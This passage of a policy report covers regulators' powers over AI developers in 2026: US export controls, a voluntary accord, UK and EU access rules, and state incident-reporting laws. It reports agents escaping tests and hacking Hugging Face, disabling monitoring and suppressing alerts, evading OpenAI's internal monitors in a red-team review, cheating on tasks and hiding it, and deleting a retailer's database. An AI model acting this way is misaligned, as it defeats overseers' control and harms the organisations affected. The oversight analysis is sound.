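On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was responding to reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

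The Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, an offer that was voluntary only in that no law required it.

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready in the same weeks, and two White House offices asked it to restrict access to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. The preview on June 26 went to about 20 companies. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the preview at the government's request, but about the partners it wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview.

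In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. He argues that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public can have them, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Conner cites an Axios report that the administration gave GPT-5.6 a "green light", and warns that a president could use such control to reward friends and punish critics. His think tank is a liberal critic of Trump, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

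The administration replies that it works with companies and does not license them. A White House spokeswoman called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it. Google's experience also supports the administration, since Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July and there is no public sign that officials delayed the release.

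The critics have the stronger argument about Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. While the controls lasted, Anthropic needed a license to give foreigners access. It could not offer the models to anyone for the first two weeks because it could not separate foreigners from its other users. It is less clear that every powerful model now needs approval, because the criteria are secret and the government is not publicly known to have permanently refused a release.

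No statute requires approval for releasing a model, but export law may give the government some control. It lets the Commerce Department require a license for sharing sensitive technology with foreigners, even inside the United States, and willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The disclaimer in the June order applies only to the section that contains it, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. It is harder to judge whether export law covers a chatbot on the open internet, partly because the government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create it through a transparent statutory process.

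Export law also lets the Commerce Department demand records and issue subpoenas, though there is no public sign that it used this power to seek Anthropic's training artifacts. The power would be hard to invoke in the retailer's case, because the retailer's database has nothing to do with foreign access to sensitive technology.

Tillipman expects the government's purchasing power to matter more than export controls. An agency could give bidders credit for submitting their models to review, and later make review a condition of the contract. Contractors would then pass the requirement on to their suppliers, including AI developers that don't sell directly to the government. Federal cloud computing followed this path. A security review that began as guidance became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and then Congress wrote it into law. The frontier framework has not reached that stage.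 But after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers know that the government can threaten their contracts, even though a court temporarily blocked the measures against the company.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed two documents about AI that are easy to confuse. One was an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. The order has legal force inside the government, but it mainly concerns vocabulary.

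The other was an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which does concern safety but has no legal force. Most of its text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment and to stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator must make an independent assessment of them. A committee of independent directors must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

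None of those reports has to go to the government. The accord also leaves open whether an auditor may see weights, logs or environments, or publish anything. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although the signatories accept that turning its terms into law later "may make sense". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

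The job of following up fell to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. In October it demanded that developers report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning carried some weight because one of the group's vice chairs was Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, which sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the same month.

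The accord had set no dates. On December 3 the White House published the deadlines it had agreed with the six companies, now listing SpaceX, xAI's parent, in place of xAI. By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything.

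### What METR learned by consent

Two METR reviews from October 2026 give a better idea of what such an auditor might see. METR has no legal powers and carried them out with the companies' agreement.

For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. With deep access, they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the testing began. A company that does not monitor a run may miss when a model starts to misbehave, which makes failures harder to trace. OpenAI has since written that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

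In its document-based review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some of the most useful evidence was in examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, a judgment that readers of the review cannot check for themselves.

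Both companies let METR publish criticism that a cautious lawyer might have advised against, and OpenAI's case shows that such criticism can change how a company trains its models. But each company had agreed in advance what METR would study and what access it would have. METR would have needed new permission to go on from OpenAI's monitoring to the scoring code of one environment. Someone investigating the deleted database would have to ask for that permission when the developer had most reason to refuse.

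### Refusal, and Britain's plans

A developer can refuse access to UK AISI or CAISI without breaking the law or being fined. The institutes can still test its released models as ordinary customers, but they lose access to versions without safeguards and to models before release. In the US, the developer would also have to consider its government contracts and the events of June 2026.

In Britain, the main consequence of withholding or delaying access has been embarrassment. Google told *Time* in 2025 that it had given UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge, but the government had no penalty to impose.

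Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give UK AISI more independence. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). UK AISI is therefore unlikely to soon gain a power to demand models.

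## What online-safety and data-protection regulators can demand from chatbot providers, 2018 to 2026

Britain's AI testers need a developer's consent, but the country's communications regulator, Ofcom, can order some chatbot companies to run a test while officials watch. This power comes from the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which covers illegal and harmful material online. Data-protection authorities across Europe have had comparable powers over companies that handle personal data since May 2018. The European Commission can also demand access to the databases and algorithms of the largest online platforms.

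### Ofcom's powers

Ofcom's main tool is the information notice. Under section 100, it can require any information it needs for its online safety work, including information the company has to obtain or generate. Ofcom can therefore require a new test, which the FTC may not be able to do. It can also require the provider of a regulated service to let an official watch remotely as its algorithms operate or a test runs, but it must give the provider at least seven days' notice.

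For an image generator, Ofcom could choose several hundred prompts, have the company run them and count the illegal images. The law firm Bristows explains in *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers* that the company can use a test environment if it has one, and that a screen share will generally be enough for remote viewing. Ofcom will usually discuss the criteria for test data well in advance. These arrangements protect users and live systems, but the advance discussion also gives the company time to prepare.

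Section 102 lets Ofcom copy any document it receives and ask the company's current or former officers to explain it. Under section 103, Ofcom can make the company name a senior manager able to ensure that it complies.

Under section 104, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a suspected failure, or require the company to appoint one Ofcom approves. The company pays for the report, and its current and former staff and relevant suppliers must give the skilled person any help they reasonably require. This may be Ofcom's best way to get evidence about training, because a machine-learning expert would know which checkpoints or filtering records to ask for.

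Once Ofcom opens an investigation, section 105 requires the provider to cooperate fully. Section 106 lets Ofcom summon the provider's current and former officers and employees for interview.

Section 107 and Schedule 12 of the Online Safety Act cover entry, inspection and audits. In some circumstances, Ofcom can enter business premises without a warrant if it gives notice, according to Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*. With a warrant, it can also seize material. These powers are of limited use against developers that keep their staff and computers in the United States.

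A provider that ignores an information notice commits an offence under section 109, punishable by a fine. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information, or destroying or encrypting material to keep it from Ofcom, can lead to up to two years in prison. Under section 110, the named senior manager can also be prosecuted for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence.

Ofcom can impose fines without a prosecution, up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for withholding information can be far smaller. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a binding request. In the most serious cases of continuing violations, Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in the UK.

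### Which chatbots the Act covers

In November 2024 Ofcom wrote an open letter to online companies explaining how the UK's Online Safety Act applied to generative AI. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, Ofcom was responding to incidents including chatbots that imitated dead British children and the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot.

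The Act covers a chatbot service if it lets users share content with other users, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. It therefore covers sites where people publish chatbots for others to use, and chatbots that search the web. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, answers only from its own model and cannot produce pornography.

A regulated service can produce unregulated content. In a February statement, Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, that a platform's duties concern user-generated content, which may not include posts from a chatbot account the platform controls.

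### The Grok investigation

These gaps became important in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create and share sexualized images of real people, including children. Many of the images appeared on Musk's social network, X. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, opened an investigation a week later and sent its first binding requests for information the week after that.

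Ofcom could investigate X because people were sharing the images there. It could not investigate xAI for creating illegal images through the separate Grok app and website, but it continued to question the company and considered whether to investigate its age checks for pornography.

By October 14 Ofcom had used its formal powers to gather an "extensive amount" of information, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X, and X had fixed the problem. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional finding against the company and planned another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualized images even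 after users told it the people shown did not consent.

Ofcom has not published its requests, so it is unclear whether any of them asked how xAI had trained Grok.

### Whether a notice could reach weights or training data

The Act's definition of information would probably not stop Ofcom from demanding weights. Section 102 covers information that is not legible, as long as the company can supply a copy that can readily be made legible. A computer can print a model's weights as numbers, although nobody could tell from the printout how the model behaves.

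Ofcom would have more trouble showing why it needed them. A notice must state why Ofcom requires the information, and the demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use it. In the Grok case, Ofcom has to decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images and took proportionate measures against them. Records showing that the training data contained sexual images of children and the results of safety tests before launch would be relevant because they could show what the company knew or should have known.

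Ofcom has less need for a copy of the weights, because the company could run a test to show which images the model produces. Ofcom would have a stronger case for demanding the weights if it suspected that the company had tested a safer version than the one customers used. But X could be liable for weak protections regardless of which part of training made Grok produce the images, so Ofcom may never need to find the cause.

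The company that runs a platform may not have the training records, but section 100 also lets Ofcom send a notice to anyone who appears to have the information, such as a model's developer. But if the developer does not provide a regulated service, Ofcom cannot require remote viewing, and the offences in section 109 do not apply. No court appears to have ruled on a demand for weights or training data under the Act.

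### Extending the Act to other chatbots

In March 2026 two ministers acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. Parliament responded the next month with section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act by regulation to any internet service that can generate AI content. The regulations could extend Ofcom's existing information and enforcement powers to these services, including those based abroad.

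The change requires regulations that both houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers must report on their progress by December 31, 2026, unless they have presented a draft by then. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), concluded that the law "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the government defends this approach, saying it still had to consult and gather evidence about which duties would work.

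The regulations can address only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for "priority offences". These include terrorism, child sexual abuse, and drugs and weapons offences (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). Ofcom could then investigate an agent that helped someone sell illegal weapons, but still not the agent that deleted the retailer's database, because an accidental deletion is neither illegal content nor a priority offence.

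### What data-protection authorities can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organization that handles personal data, whatever service it offers. It defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. Training data for large language models nearly always includes such information, because developers collect so much text from the web.

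Article 58 of the GDPR gives each national authority three main investigative powers that could reach a developer:

- It can order the company to provide any information the authority needs for its work, and can carry out data-protection audits.
- It can obtain access to all personal data and all other information it needs.
- It can enter the company's premises and gain access to its data-processing equipment, subject to national rules that may require a court's permission.

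A data-protection authority can demand access without first proving a violation. A company that refuses may face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can also restrict or ban the company's use of personal data, which could force the company to withdraw a chatbot.

These powers clearly cover training data that includes personal data, but regulators have disagreed about whether model weights are personal data too. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because it contains word fragments and numerical relationships but no record of any individual. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, advised more cautiously that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of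 extracting that data from it is insignificant, and that authorities should judge each model separately.

This dispute has a limited effect on access, because an authority may also demand information that is not personal data if it is necessary for an investigation. If a company claims that its model is anonymous, the authority has a good reason to test the claim, and a serious test could require access to the weights. The company could offer to run the test itself, but the authority could instead use its right to inspect equipment. Reinforcement-learning environments that contain no personal data are harder for an authority to obtain, unless they help explain how the model uses or reveals such data.

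The one-stop-shop rule restricts which authority can act. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority therefore leads cases involving many American technology companies, including X and, since February 2024, OpenAI.

### The UK's information and assessment notices

Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under section 142 of its Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can send a company an information notice requiring it to answer questions. Since 2025, the Act has also explicitly allowed the ICO to demand documents. If the company does not comply, the ICO can ask a court to order it to do so.

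An assessment notice under section 146 can go further and require a company to let officials enter its premises, examine documents and equipment, watch it process data and interview staff. Officials can also ask for copies. The ICO can seek a search warrant under Schedule 15. It can also fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover for ignoring either kind of notice. Destroying or falsifying information to keep it from the ICO is a crime.

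In February 2026 the ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI. According to Ofcom's February statement, it covers the "development and deployment" of Grok, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. The ICO's investigation comes closer than Ofcom's to examining how training contributed to a failure.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

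Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to halt a major chatbot. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

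The Garante then said it would lift the order if OpenAI published an explanation of how it used data for training, identified a legal basis for that use, let people object to the use of their data and introduced age checks. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after making enough of the changes to satisfy the Garante. The Garante had no special AI powers, yet it changed how OpenAI dealt with the public within a month. Its conditions did not require OpenAI to hand over a model or dataset.

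The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 bug that exposed users' data. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

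OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee, and annulled it in March 2026. The Garante can now appeal only to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court.

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek which personal data it collected, where the data came from and what it used to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days of asking, the Garante found the reply completely unsatisfactory and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order gave Italian users some protection but produced no evidence about how DeepSeek trained its models.

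### Ireland's inquiries into Grok

In August 2024, before Grok's image scandal, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and the case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent. The settlement did not require X to destroy any model it had already trained.

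In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully and transparently to train Grok. Irish law lets the DPC demand information, inspect premises and require reports. It could reasonably ask which posts were in the dataset, how X selected them and which versions of Grok were trained on them. The DPC has not published its demands.

A second Irish inquiry, into the sexualized images, followed in February 2026. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a decision. Any fine would be open to challenge in the Irish courts, so a final answer on the training data could take years.

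### The EU's access to platforms' databases and algorithms

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but only after the European Commission formally designates them.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can demand the data it needs to check whether a designated service is complying, and the company must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms when asked. Article 67 lets the Commission request information, and Article 69 lets inspectors enter premises, copy records and require explanations of algorithms. Article 72 gives the most direct access, because the Commission can order a company to open its databases and algorithms and can send outside experts to examine them.

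The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for refusing an inspection or an order under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act. It can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a large company, these daily penalties would soon far exceed the FTC's.

The Commission has used some of these powers against X. In January 2025 it requested internal documents about the system that recommends posts, and technical access to interfaces that would let it check how widely posts spread. On January 26, 2026, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok to the platform. It had already ordered X to retain documents about Grok.

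The Commission could use its powers over Grok because X was already a designated platform. A chatbot offered separately must qualify as a platform or search engine in its own right. ChatGPT's search feature is the clearest candidate. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation, and the Commission was then considering designating it. Designation would not obviously give the Commission access to every model OpenAI trains, because the company could argue, for example, that a coding agent sold to businesses is a different service.

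An "algorithm" could reasonably include a model's weights, and a "database" could include its training data, though neither reading is certain. The Commission would also have to link its demand to the duties in the Digital Services Act. For Grok, it might cite the risk of spreading illegal images.

### A power for each kind of harm

The Grok scandal led several regulators to investigate the same chatbot, each on a different legal question. Ofcom looked at X's protections against illegal content, the data-protection authorities looked at the use of personal data, and the Commission looked at the risks on a very large platform. None of these regulators has a general duty to work out why a model misbehaved.

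In October 2026 the British government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models, according to an opinion article by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data center used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power too late for proper scrutiny. The power focuses on cybersecurity, so it would suit a case where an AI agent deleted a power company's records, but an ordinary retailer might not be important enough for the law to cover its supplier.

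The GDPR could help the retailer only if the deleted database held personal data, such as customers' names and addresses, and not just stock levels. Accidental loss of personal data can count as a data breach, which a European retailer must normally report to its data-protection authority within 72 hours if people may be harmed. The authority could then question the retailer and, if the AI developer had handled the data on the retailer's behalf, the developer too. It might ask whether the developer knew that its agent tended to delete live data, and demand the relevant tests and training records.

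## Incident-reporting laws in California and New York, 2025 to 2027

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report some failures of their models. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither lets the state demand weights, training data or logs after receiving a report. Neither would require a report about a retailer's deleted database, which the retailer may have to report under European privacy law because of the personal data in it.

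### What counts as a reportable incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, was enacted in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, but SB 53 explicitly counts the computation used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

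The definition refers to computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so SB 53 would probably not cover a startup that only fine-tunes another company's finished model.

The law defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
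- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price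 does not count as property loss.

The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definitions and applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original would have covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and this wording suited agents better than the definition that replaced it.

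### The deleted database and a break-in

Neither law covers the retailer's loss. Nobody was hurt, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply. Customer records may well count as property, because both laws include intangible property, but their loss would have to cost more than $1 billion to qualify as a catastrophe. The deception clause covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply even if the agent had told the retailer that the backup was intact.

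Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and breaks into another company's servers, injuring nobody. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage would again have to exceed $1 billion. Only the deception clause could arguably apply. If the agent had disguised its activity to evade the developer's monitoring, a regulator could call that a deceptive technique. The developer could answer that the agent had merely found a gap in the network, or that the test was designed to elicit such behavior. The second answer would be weak if the test measured hacking skill, since such a test is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the regulator would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

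In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

An episode that OpenAI disclosed in October comes closer to the definition. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. These agents were doing internal work, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. There is no public record of whether it filed a report.

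The two laws also do not require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone dies or is injured. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes thefts causing property loss, but that definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not expand the duty to report.

### What the states receive

In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's disaster response. In New York, they will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The original RAISE Act gave the attorney general a larger role, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

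| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers whose models have the required link to New York |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the DFS |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
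| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the large developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
| Public access | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymized annual totals from 2027 | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymized annual totals from 2028 |
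| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power in the law to demand weights, data or logs | None | None, though the office may add reporting requirements |

In both states, an incident report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

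Summaries of internal-use assessments could sometimes be more useful to an investigator than incident reports. Only large developers submit them, and they cover the risks of models used by a company's own staff, which may include unreleased models. A developer might disclose in a summary that an agent had evaded oversight months before a customer had trouble with it. But the developer conducts the assessment and writes the summary, and the state does not automatically receive the underlying transcripts.

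In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large developers are subject to them. Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents but would not owe these penalties if they failed to. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that could owe it.

Both laws also require large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. The required frameworks and reports are the same in both states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

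New York also requires a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement identifies the company's main owners and three contacts, including a primary contact who must receive official inquiries. Failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day. The office is funded much like a bank supervisor, but the RAISE Act does not give it a bank examiner's right to inspect.

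### A report is the developer's own account

The developer would have to file a report if the deleted database had belonged to a large payments company, the loss had exceeded $1 billion, and the agent had evaded the company's control. The developer might write that the agent had acted on an ambiguous instruction from an authenticated administrator. Neither law would require it to attach the instruction, the deployment logs or the scoring code from training.

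Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that had not yet examined its reinforcement-learning environments might honestly blame the instruction. The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

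The offices must review the reports they receive, but SB 53 gives California's office no express right to ask follow-up questions. New York's office can ask questions through the developer's contact, but the Act sets no specific penalty for not answering. That office may also consider new reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". It could use this power to require a second report on the incident's cause, covering recent changes in training and the results of tests on earlier checkpoints. A demand for the checkpoints themselves would be harder to describe as a reporting requirement.

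Earlier versions of both laws provided for more outside scrutiny. A draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology companies' lobbying had weakened the law. New York's original text also required annual independent audits and gave two state bodies access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Those audits would have given outsiders a regular reason to look at internal records, though to check whether a company followed its safety protocol, not to investigate a particular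 failure.

### Subpoenas under general state powers

State attorneys general can seek evidence without using the reporting laws. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, investigate matters within their authority and subpoena testimony, writings and tangible things. If a company refuses, a court can order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. California's definition of a "writing" includes symbols recorded and stored by any method. Training logs and scoring code should qualify, and the attorney general could argue that weights do too.

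SB 53 makes this subpoena power more useful. A large developer violates the law if it fails to report an incident or to follow its own published framework, so the attorney general can investigate suspected failures of either kind. If the developer committed in its framework to test whether its agents evade oversight, the test results would be relevant. They might also show when in training the behavior appeared.

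New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating deceptive business practices or persistent fraud or illegality. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) also has a general subpoena power under the Financial Services Law. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the RAISE Act gives the DFS direct authority over large AI developers that are not financial companies, which supports the argument that the DFS may subpoena them. A developer could reply that the Act is outside the Financial Services Law, has no subpoena clause of its own and leaves the main penalties to the attorney general. The attorney general's power is therefore the safer basis for a demand.

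### California's case against OpenAI

California has already used its general powers to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

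Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is correct, investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that had not been made public. The state might have received confidential reports on some of them under SB 53, but its conclusion about the Hugging Face hack suggests that few would have met the law's reporting criteria.

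Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend heavily on whether the court counted each incident or each misled user as a violation.

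California is suing OpenAI and considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

The lawsuit may give the state more access to training evidence than the reporting law can. Bonta accuses OpenAI of training models that cheat on tasks and conceal their misbehavior, Boone reported. That makes the rewards used in training relevant, so the state could use pretrial discovery to ask for the environments in which the agents allegedly learned to cheat. There is no public sign that the state has obtained any environments or weights.

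The hack also changed the debate over SB 53. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

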